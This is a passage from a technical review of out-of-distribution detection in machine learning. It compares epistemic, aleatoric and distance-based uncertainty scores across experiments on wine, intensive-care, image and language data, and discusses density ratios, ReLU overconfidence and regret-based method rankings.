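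The cause is probably the same as with the blurred images, since some white wines had much noisier outcomes than others. If so, the size of the drop depends on the noise the researchers chose. With constant noise, the true total and epistemic variances would have ranked the wines in the same order. The result shows that total uncertainty can do much worse than epistemic uncertainty, but not that it usually does.

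Red wines are also easy to tell from white ones by distance alone, so Wizgall and colleagues ran a second version of the test with, on average, 134 wines of each colour, selected so that both groups had the same spread of Mahalanobis distances from the training data. The table gives AUROCs for the epistemic scores and three references.

| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace network, best variant | 0.982 | 0.580 |
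| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the 10 nearest training wines | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Classifier trained on the two colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

VLGP is a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model over functions, that also estimates how the noise varies. No uncertainty method beat the Mahalanobis distance on the full set. Training choices also affected the scores. The best Laplace network used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances between inputs. Without spectral normalisation, the same method scored 0.933.

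Wizgall and colleagues had also ranked the methods directly on epistemic quality, by how well their epistemic estimates followed the ideal learner's over 13 data sets. They compared this ranking with the OOD ranking using Kendall's $W$, which for two rankings is 1 if they are identical and 0.5 if they are unrelated. $W$ was 0.89 for the full set of wines but 0.64 for the matched set. When they used the ideal learner's variance as the standard instead, $W$ was 0.92 for the full set and 0.49 for the matched set.

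In the matched test, the ensemble ranked first because its members disagreed more about red wines. VLGP's uncertainty hardly changed between the two colours, but it followed the ideal variance far better overall. After adjustment for distance, its correlation with that variance was 0.90, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. A high OOD ranking is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

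In the versions of the data where the ideal variance could be calculated exactly, it separated the matched wines with an AUROC of only 0.643. The trained classifier reached 0.954, so better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not have closed the gap.

Wizgall and colleagues caution that one pair of data sets can illustrate the relationship between OOD detection and epistemic quality but not establish it. The matched groups are also small, and the evidential network's AUROC on the full set has a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.63.

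### Newborns and intensive care

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, trained Bayesian networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, using 44 measurements per patient from the MIMIC-III hospital database. They used 5,400 newborns as the OOD inputs. They also trained networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten Japanese characters. All four scores in the table come from the same trained networks, with results averaged over five random seeds. The ratio is the mean OOD score divided by the mean in-distribution score.

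| Score | Newborns: AUROC | Newborns: ratio | Characters: AUROC | Characters: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.688 | 1.24 | 0.665 | 2.07 |
| Summed variance | 0.778 | 1.71 | 0.710 | 5.92 |
| Mutual information | 0.802 | 1.61 | 0.724 | 5.92 |
| Weighted variance | 0.815 | 1.62 | 0.735 | 6.43 |

The confidence score flags inputs whose most probable class has a low probability. The other three scores are epistemic. Summed variance is the trace of the epistemic matrix of class probabilities, and mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Toure and Stephens propose the weighted variance, which divides each class's variance by twice that class's average probability and adds the results.

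On the newborns, summed variance had the largest ratio of means but the lowest AUROC of the epistemic scores. Toure and Stephens explain that its values cluster near zero for both groups of patients and share a long upper tail. The two groups therefore overlap despite the large difference in their means. Researchers who compare only average uncertainties could easily choose the wrong score.

For the patients, these scores also compare total and epistemic uncertainty directly. Let $\bar p$ be the average predicted probability of death and $v$ its variance across the sampled networks. If we drop one of the two classes, the matrices become single numbers:

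$$T=\bar p(1-\bar p),\qquad E=v,\qquad A=\bar p(1-\bar p)-v.$$

Low confidence in the average prediction ranks patients exactly as $T$ does, because both are highest when $\bar p$ is one half. Summed variance is $2v$, so it ranks them as $E$ does. Weighted variance comes to

$$\frac{v}{2\bar p}+\frac{v}{2(1-\bar p)}=\frac{v}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}=\frac{E}{2T},$$

which is half the epistemic share of the total. It ranks patients in the same order as the ratio $T/A$. The AUROCs are therefore 0.688 for total uncertainty, 0.778 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.815 for the ratio, all from the same networks and the same patients.

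The advantage of the ratio may not hold for other models. When Toure and Stephens used an ensemble of networks on the same patients, the three epistemic scores had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.750, 0.752 and 0.753. Summed variance again had the highest ratio of means, at 2.72.

### How strongly the two estimates correlate

The three ROC curves can differ only if the scores rank inputs differently. In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh observed in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that aleatoric and epistemic estimates often have a high rank correlation. They used this correlation as one test of whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

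Later work suggests that a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is less of a problem than it seemed. Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two must correlate. Wizgall and colleagues knew the true noise and the ideal learner's variance, so they could measure how much correlation to expect, and found an average rank correlation of 0.42. One reason for the correlation is that a learner can infer less about the underlying function where outcomes are noisier.

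By that standard, many methods did reasonably well. The correlation was 0.36 for an ensemble of networks, 0.46 for SNGP, 0.51 for VLGP and 0.57 for the evidential network. The tree-based evidential model's correlation of 1.00 was far too high. However, a correlation close to the true value doesn't make the estimates accurate, and the methods ranked differently by excess correlation than by accuracy.

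The way a network is trained may matter as well as the uncertainty formula. Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which adds aleatoric uncertainty, and measured how much mutual information, their epistemic estimate, changed. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. When they trained only a Bayesian final layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network, it changed by between 0.7% and 1.8%.

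Toure and Stephens attribute this difference to the training method and suggest that it partly explains the high correlations of 2024. But the frozen network also had a different architecture from the one trained from scratch, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who uses a frozen network should check whether noisy familiar inputs raise its epistemic score.

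### The case for aleatoric uncertainty

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, point out that several successful detectors use aleatoric uncertainty alone. They explain this by how people build image datasets. Suppose several annotators label each picture as a cat or a dog, and the builders keep only the pictures on which everyone agrees. An annotator shown a radio recognizes it, but neither label fits, so they have to pick one at random. The annotators then disagree, and the builders discard the picture. The uncertainty is aleatoric because knowing more about radios would not settle which label to choose.

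If an annotator chooses class $y$ with probability $p_y$, the probability that $S$ independent annotators fail to agree is

$$1-\sum_y p_y^S.$$

Wang and Aitchison use $S=10$. With two classes, the formula gives 0.10 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, 0.65 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.998 when they are equal. High aleatoric uncertainty therefore means that the picture probably has no proper label.

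The argument covers only one type of OOD input. A cartoon of a dog still has a correct label, so annotators would agree on the label however unfamiliar the cartoon was to the network. For a model that predicts the ball's position, the closest equivalent to the radio is an image of a table with no ball on it.

A network also has to learn to be uncertain about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Wang and Aitchison trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane. It was very certain even far from the training data, and uncertain only in a narrow band near the boundary between the classes. Outlier exposure addresses this by adding examples of OOD inputs to the training data. Wang and Aitchison's formula supplies a likelihood for these examples, so a Bayesian network can learn from them as it does from labelled ones.

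They compared an ordinary Bayesian network, a single network with an existing form of outlier exposure, and their own Bayesian network with outlier exposure. The outliers were small, unlabelled ImageNet pictures. These are the AUROCs on the two sets of real photographs, averaged over six runs:

| Training set | OOD set | Bayesian only | Outliers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
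| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The combined method reached 1.00 every time on artificial noise and computer-generated blobs. Over all ten tests, the Bayesian network and the single network with outliers each beat the other five times.

Every figure uses total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the average prediction. For the single network this is purely aleatoric, because there is only one set of weights. The results therefore compare three differently trained models, not three scores from one model, and can't show whether the aleatoric part of the combined method would have done better by itself. They support using total uncertainty when training has included outliers, since the aleatoric part then carries information about unfamiliar inputs. The models in the wine test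 had seen no outliers, so there was no such reason to expect their aleatoric estimates to help.

### Epistemic scores against confidence and distance

A last-layer ensemble produces an epistemic score with little compute. It puts many small output layers, called heads, on top of one frozen network and measures how much their outputs differ. Because the heads all use the same features, they tend to converge on the same function, and the differences disappear. Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*. One penalises similarity between the heads' weights, and the other penalises correlation between the values the heads compute.

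The experiment used 32 heads on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the measure of their disagreement. The near OOD inputs came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far OOD inputs were handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearby training features | 0.887 | 0.934 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 | 0.920 |
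| Low confidence, original network | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement, plain heads | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Disagreement, weight penalty | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| Disagreement, correlation penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 |

The correlation penalty clearly improved the epistemic score, but only to about the level of the original network's confidence, which is purely aleatoric in Wang and Aitchison's sense. The distance to nearby training features did better than both. Gillis and colleagues do not claim the best detection results, and they note that this distance score requires storing and searching the features of the whole training set.

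As the correlation penalty increased, disagreement among the heads kept rising, but the AUROCs peaked and then fell to 0.765 for near-OOD inputs and 0.833 for far-OOD inputs.

The same pattern was clearer with a smaller, less accurate network. This network was trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The other five served as near-OOD inputs, and images of house numbers served as far-OOD inputs. Each ensemble had ten members.

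| Model | Variance of predictions (thousandths) | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, low confidence | – | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads, weight penalty | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads, correlation penalty | 9.3 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Ten separate networks | 22.1 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The correlation penalty raised the variance on familiar inputs more than a hundredfold, but the AUROCs went down. A constant increase in disagreement cannot improve the AUROC, because it affects familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally. On the house numbers, a single network's confidence had a higher average AUROC than the epistemic score from ten separate networks, although the single network's results varied a good deal between runs.

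Epistemic scores did better in a larger benchmark. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, to apply many of these methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and averaged the results over three runs. With images of textures, plants and animals as far OOD inputs, ensembles of separately trained networks clearly beat a single network, as did CreRL, which represents uncertainty by a set of candidate distributions. The contrast with last-layer ensembles suggests that separate training can be worth the extra computation on a strong network.

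Hofman, Damke and colleagues also tested how well uncertainty identifies the network's mistakes, and the single network was highly competitive on that task. However, they used total uncertainty to detect mistakes and epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, so their benchmark does not compare the two types of uncertainty on the same task.

Evidential methods were among the worst at both. One of them, PostNet, computes its evidence from the density of nearby training data, but on ImageNet this was not enough to make its epistemic score competitive.

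## Why uncertainty and unfamiliarity can come apart

In the comparisons so far, simple distances from the training data often matched or beat the epistemic scores, partly because the best possible OOD detector does not measure uncertainty about the outcome.

### The best possible score

Suppose that images of the table come in four kinds, and that we know how common each kind is among in-distribution and OOD images.

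| Kind of image | In-distribution share | OOD share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, sharp | 70% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Daylight, blurred | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Lamplight, sharp | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Lamplight, blurred | 1% | 40% | 40 |

Flagging a kind of image adds its in-distribution share to the false positive rate and its OOD share to the true positive rate. The best detector therefore starts with the kinds that have the highest ratio of OOD share to in-distribution share. It catches 40% of the OOD images at a false positive rate of 1%, and 80% at a rate of 5%. Its AUROC is 0.93, compared with 0.645 for a score that responded only to blur, as an aleatoric score might.

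The Neyman–Pearson lemma extends this reasoning to continuous inputs. If $p_{\text{id}}$ and $p_{\text{ood}}$ are the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs, the score

$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

has the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate. Paplhám and colleagues point out that this ratio depends only on the inputs, not on the outcome or the loss. A model that predicts the ball's position and one that predicts its colour would have the same optimal score, even if position were hard to predict and colour easy.

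The ratio of OOD density to in-distribution density depends on which OOD inputs arrive. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, so the best detector flags large values, and its AUROC is 0.92. If the OOD inputs had mean $-2$ instead, that detector's AUROC would be 0.08. We can't tell from the training data alone whether to flag large or small values.

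### Uncertainty about labels

Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which label to assign, not where the input came from. A photograph of a desk with a screen and a mug is familiar, but a good classifier should be uncertain about it because more than one label fits. A classifier of cats and dogs may be sure about an aeroplane if it shares the features that separate the two animals.

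The first problem occurred in networks trained on ImageNet. Their predictions were much more uncertain for familiar photographs that showed objects from several classes than for other familiar photographs. The uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when used to separate these multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from new classes.

The scores also often missed OOD images. On striped textures, they did about as well as chance. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the scores missed more than 60% of the OOD images on average across 14 networks and several OOD sets.

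Li and colleagues found similar failures in BART, a language model they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, its uncertainty missed more than 95% of the examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two collections that were new to the model. A random score would miss 95%. SNLI is a weak example, though, because it uses the same three labels as the training data. BART's uncertainty may have been low there because its answers were right, which is a failure of OOD detection but not necessarily a problem for the user.

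### What happens as training data grow

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from those with ambiguous labels. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as the training set grows, and that uncertainty about a model's parameters can vanish in the limit of infinite data. The density ratio doesn't shrink, because a night-time image is just as unlike the training data whether the model was trained on a thousand daytime images or a million.

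In one experiment, a Bayesian final layer learned to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a network trained on ImageNet. With more training data, the plausible parameters concentrated around a single setting, and OOD detection worsened until it was close to that of an ordinary network with fixed weights.

This is a serious objection, but shrinking epistemic uncertainty doesn't by itself change how inputs are ranked. In linear regression with a flat prior, duplicating every training point halves the leverage of every input, so the epistemic ROC curve stays the same. The total score, however, moves towards the aleatoric score. The experiment seems to have used the confidence of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, so its result may not carry over to a purely epistemic score.

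Epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere only if the in-distribution data determine the model's behaviour everywhere. Enough points between 0 and 1 determine a straight line's height at 10, but they don't determine the value there of a model that can bend freely outside the training range. Whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more data therefore depends on the model, and the mechanisms below matter more for any particular detector.

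### Outputs with a bounded range

Bartley and colleagues give a simple case in which variance falls with distance from the data. A logistic regression predicts a probability from one input, for example

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The outcome is either 0 or 1, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. As $x$ grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the variance approaches zero.

| Input | Probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|
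| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

If the training inputs lie between $-2$ and 2, the input at 10 is the least familiar of the four but has by far the lowest variance, so a threshold on variance would accept it as in-distribution.

Uncertainty about the slope helps flag distant inputs only if the slope's sign is in doubt. Far from the data, every positive slope gives a probability near 1 and every negative slope gives one near 0. If all the plausible slopes are positive, the predictions agree and the epistemic variance disappears too. If 10% of them are negative, the epistemic variance approaches $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ as the input moves farther away.

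### ReLU networks far from the data

Many neural networks can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw class scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this structure to prove that confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction away from the origin.

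The proof has two steps. Moving an input $x$ outwards means multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions with flat sides, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the vector of class scores is

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a,$$

with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, the scores of any two classes move apart in proportion to $\alpha$ for almost every $x$. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives nearly all the probability to the class whose score grows fastest.

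For example, if there are two classes and one scores $0.5\alpha-1$ higher than the other, its probability is 0.73 at $\alpha=4$, 0.98 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha=20$. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the input has to be farther away before the probability reaches the same values.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note. It is more relevant to measurements such as a patient's laboratory results, where one faulty reading can be enormous.

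*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studied that kind of shift by increasing one feature while holding the others fixed. It proved that, under mild conditions on the network, the network's uncertainty settles at a fixed level as that feature grows. It extended the result to ensembles and networks with distributions over their weights, and to several uncertainty scores, including the variance of the predicted probabilities and the mutual information. It concluded that such models can't reliably detect OOD inputs.

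That fixed level isn't always low. Suppose an ensemble has ten members and two classes, and each member is nearly certain of its answer far from the data. The variance of the predicted probability then depends only on how many members predict each class. It is 0 if they all agree, 0.09 if one disagrees and 0.25 if they split evenly. An even split would exceed most thresholds. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, so a distant input may score lower than a familiar one near the boundary between the classes.

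The same geometry affects a network that predicts the ball's position differently, because its outputs have no upper limit. The means predicted by two ensemble members usually move apart in proportion to distance. The epistemic determinant for two outputs therefore eventually grows with the fourth power of distance, unless the members' deviations all lie along one line.

The network outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ form the Cholesky factor of the noise matrix, so the aleatoric log-determinant is $2(a+c)$. Far from the data, $a$ and $c$ are linear in $\alpha$, with slopes that come from patterns in the training data that may have nothing to do with the distant region. The log-determinant therefore either rises or falls without limit, and if it falls, the determinant approaches zero on the least familiar inputs.

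### New inputs with old features

Training does not push a network to learn features that don't help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The network classified 95% of familiar photographs correctly, but its features for the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

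If a dog and a cat have identical features, any score computed from those features will also be identical for both, whether it comes from a covariance matrix, an evidence value or an ensemble of output layers. Ensembles of separately trained networks have a better chance of telling dogs from cats because their members learn different features, but training does not directly reward any member for making that distinction.

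To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them using in-distribution and OOD labels, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

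For most networks, a bigger problem was that useful features were mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best on a given OOD set raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. As in the bell-curve example, the best directions depended on the OOD inputs.

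### Ensemble members that err alike

An ensemble's disagreement measures how far its members are from one another, not how far they are from the truth. For one predicted quantity with true mean $f$, and with $\bar\mu$ as the average of the member predictions $\mu_m$,

$$\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-f)^2=(\bar\mu-f)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The last term is the epistemic variance. The term before it is the squared error the members have in common, and it doesn't affect the score.

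Suppose every ensemble member fits a straight line to outcomes that follow $y=x^2$, with plenty of training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. All the lines are close to $y=x-\tfrac16$. At $x=3$ they all predict about 2.8, although the correct answer is 9. The members agree because they all assume a linear relationship, which fails outside the training range.

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in a 2026 study cited by Paplhám and colleagues. They retrained models on many data sets drawn from a known process and compared the models' true errors with their uncertainty estimates. The estimates captured part of the variation between trained models but none of the bias the models shared.

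An experiment on medical images gives indirect evidence of the same thing. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify microscope images of blood cells and tested them on increasingly corrupted images. They compared methods that output a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions. Most of the earlier methods obtain this set from disagreement among models trained on the same data. As the corruption worsened, accuracy fell sharply but the earlier methods' sets grew only slightly, apparently because the models were making similar mistakes.

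### Priors that do not encode distance

A Bayesian model's epistemic uncertainty depends on its prior as well as its data. The prior includes a covariance $k(x,x')$, which describes how strongly the true function's value at $x$ is related to its value at $x'$. With one training input at 0, a prior variance of 1 there and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance at a new input is

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,0)^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

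The first term is the prior variance at the new input, and the second is the reduction from the training point. The variance rises with distance only if the prior makes distant values nearly independent and the prior variance does not fall. The table compares three priors with $\sigma^2=0.25$.

| Prior | At 0 | At 3 | At 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values less related as distance grows | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
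| Function repeats every 3 units | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A single bump of unknown height at 0 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0 |

All three models have the same training point and the same uncertainty there, but their predictions away from it differ. The first prior uses $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, and its uncertainty returns to the prior level away from the data. Under the second, the training point is equally informative about the function at 3 and at 30. Under the third, the function is $we^{-x^2/2}$ with unknown $w$, so the model has almost no uncertainty far from the data, where the function must be close to zero.

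The third prior resembles some practical models, such as the ridge regression in Paplhám and colleagues' small example. That regression is a sum of narrow bumps, so its epistemic variance would shrink towards zero outside the range that the bumps cover. Their test inputs stay within that range, so this doesn't affect their results.

The usual prior for a ReLU network gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution. Under this prior, the output's variance grows with the input's distance from the origin, not its distance from the training data. If black pixels have the value 0, the output for an all-black image therefore has lower prior variance than the output for a bright photograph similar to the training images.

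### Training on sample outliers

One response to these failures is outlier exposure, which Wang and Aitchison combined with a Bayesian network. Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers. Half were training images with shuffled pixels and half had random pixels, and they applied some smoothing to both kinds. They added a loss term that penalised the network's highest class probability on each noise image.

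This lowered confidence on the noise images but not always on slightly altered versions of them. In a second method, they changed the pixels of each noise image by up to 0.3, searched for the version that produced the highest confidence, and penalised the confidence on that version instead. They report much lower confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task.

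The method assumes that the outliers hardly overlap with the in-distribution inputs, which is a safe assumption for random noise. For good detection, the outliers must also resemble the OOD inputs encountered in use. An ideal classifier trained to separate training inputs from outliers ranks inputs by the ratio of outlier density to training-input density. In the bell-curve example, outliers centred on 2 would give the optimal detector for OOD inputs centred on 2, but that detector would have an AUROC of 0.08 on OOD inputs centred on $-2$.

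Li and colleagues saw this dependence in a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They also found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with outliers from another collection became better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. A network trained to be uncertain about anything unusual is less likely to recognise an unusual picture of a dog. For users who want correct answers on such pictures, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the better detection.

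An extra class can also help even when the outliers are poorly matched, but only extremely far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially constructed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, and that in ReLU networks this class eventually dominates the original ones. This removes the problem Hein and colleagues identified, but gives no comparable guarantee for a dog whose features lie among those of cats.

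### Distance-aware networks

Another approach is to make the model's predictions depend on distance from the training inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose class scores are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training inputs, behaves in the opposite way to a ReLU network. Far from every training input, all the bumps are close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$.

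The theorem specifies how far is enough. Let $\gamma$ control how narrow the bumps are, and let $w$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\log\left(\frac{w}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $w=100$, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 at distances of about 2.64 or more.

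An ensemble of these networks would have high total uncertainty but almost no epistemic uncertainty far from the data, because all its members would predict $1/K$. An evaluator using only the epistemic curve would wrongly conclude that the ensemble could not detect distant inputs. A Gaussian process with the first prior in the table above does better here because its plausible functions disagree far from the data.

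SNGP, one of the detectors in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' threshold test, is a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. It also uses spectral normalisation to keep distances between features related to distances between inputs. This relies on distance between inputs being a good measure of unfamiliarity, which it often isn't for photographs. Shifting a familiar picture by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, while adding a small but important new object changes only a few.

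### Comparing each input with the training data

Löhr and colleagues proposed CreWare in October 2026. It measures familiarity after training by storing the features of the training inputs and comparing each new input with them. A training input gets a weight near 1 if its features are close to those of the new input and near 0 if they are far away. The weights for each class add up to the evidence for that class, and the total across classes is $e(x)$.

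The evidence determines the credal set. If $\hat p$ is the vector of class shares in the evidence, the set contains every distribution $p$ with

$$\operatorname{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\alpha$ is a plausibility level, set to 0.95 in the OOD tests. Little evidence gives a large set. If all the nearby training inputs belong to one class, the lowest plausible probability of that class is $0.95^{1/e(x)}$. That is 0.995 when the total evidence is 10, 0.60 when it is 0.1 and 0.006 when it is 0.01.

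The OOD score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. Löhr and colleagues compared it with six other credal methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| OOD set | CreWare | Best other credal method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| House numbers (far) | 0.980 | 0.972 |
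| Places (far) | 0.941 | 0.920 |

The gains are small but consistent. On the corrupted blood-cell images, CreWare's sets also grew substantially as accuracy fell, unlike those of the earlier methods. However, the OOD comparison omits simple feature distances. The total evidence itself measures how densely the training features cover the area around an input, so a distance score might have done as well as the credal set.

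Löhr and colleagues don't claim to resolve Li and colleagues' critique. Their method assumes that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, and they list its dependence on feature quality as a limitation. In the experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the dogs' features would probably resemble the cats', so the method would likely count plenty of evidence for the dogs.

### Density models

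The optimal score is a density ratio, so one alternative is to ignore the labels and model the density of the training inputs. This gives only the denominator, $p_{\text{id}}(x)$. Flagging low-density inputs is optimal if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space, but they rarely are.

In the bell-curve example with OOD inputs centred on 2, a perfect model of the training density flags inputs far from 0 on either side. Its AUROC is 0.855, compared with 0.92 for the likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues use this example to show that a worse density model can be a better detector. As the model's centre moves from 0 towards minus infinity, its fit to the training data worsens but its AUROC rises towards the optimum. The shifted model would fail if the OOD inputs were on the other side of 0.

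Density also depends on how we describe the input. Suppose each input is a single distance, and the density is the same at 1 metre and 10 metres. If we use the logarithm of the distance instead, the density at 10 metres is ten times the density at 1 metre. A detector based on density could therefore rank the two inputs equally under one description and very differently under the other. The density ratio doesn't have this problem, because both of its densities at a given input change by the same factor.

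In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be unusual. For example, typical draws from the 2,000-feature bell curve in Maciejewski and colleagues' experiment lie far from its mean. An input exactly at the mean has the highest density, so a density detector would never flag it. Measuring how typical an input's density is would catch this case, but Li and colleagues warn that typicality has several definitions and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

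Their experiments suggest that these difficulties matter in practice:

- They fitted a bell curve to each ImageNet class in a network's feature space, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrices with the identity matrix. The density model got worse at every step, and OOD detection got better.
- They trained models called normalizing flows, which compute an exact density, on photographs of celebrities' faces. Models that gave new faces higher density weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.
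- A diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly when they used its training loss as an OOD score.

These results show that improving a density model does not reliably improve a detector. Density may still be useful, since feature distances did well in several of the comparisons in the previous section.

### Ranking methods by regret

If detecting OOD inputs and estimating epistemic uncertainty are different problems, the methods that do best on one need not do best on the other. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by ranking 14 uncertainty methods on both. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, SNGP, evidential networks, PostNet and a last-layer Laplace approximation.

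For epistemic uncertainty, they needed the true regret, and therefore the true distribution of outcomes for each input. Ordinary data sets give only one label per input, so they used data sets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the true distribution. These were CIFAR-10H, eight collections of real-world images (including plankton, tree species and medical scans), and APPA-REAL, which contains people's guesses of the ages of faces.

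The size of the regret depends on the loss. Suppose 90% of annotators call an image a cat, and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Under log loss, which penalises low probabilities for the observed label, the regret is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.55}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.45}\approx0.29.$$

The regret is zero under a loss that counts only wrong answers, because the network still picks the most popular label. The main results use log loss for classification and absolute error for age.

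To score a method, they discarded the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty and measured the average regret on the rest, for every possible share discarded. A method does well if its estimates identify the inputs with high regret. They normalised the scores so that a more accurate network would not automatically do better, and ranked the 14 methods. They then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by AUROC for OOD detection. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

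| Data set | Regret rankings from two seeds | Regret and OOD rankings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 near, 0.04 far |
| Benthic | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| MiceBone | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Pig | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Treeversity#1 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 near, 0.47 far |

The median for the eight real-world collections is 0.21. It excludes Plankton, Turkey and QualityMRI, where the regret rankings from two seeds did not agree significantly. Instability can't explain the low correlations on CIFAR-10H, since the regret ranking hardly changed between seeds. The OOD rankings were also consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between near and far OOD inputs.

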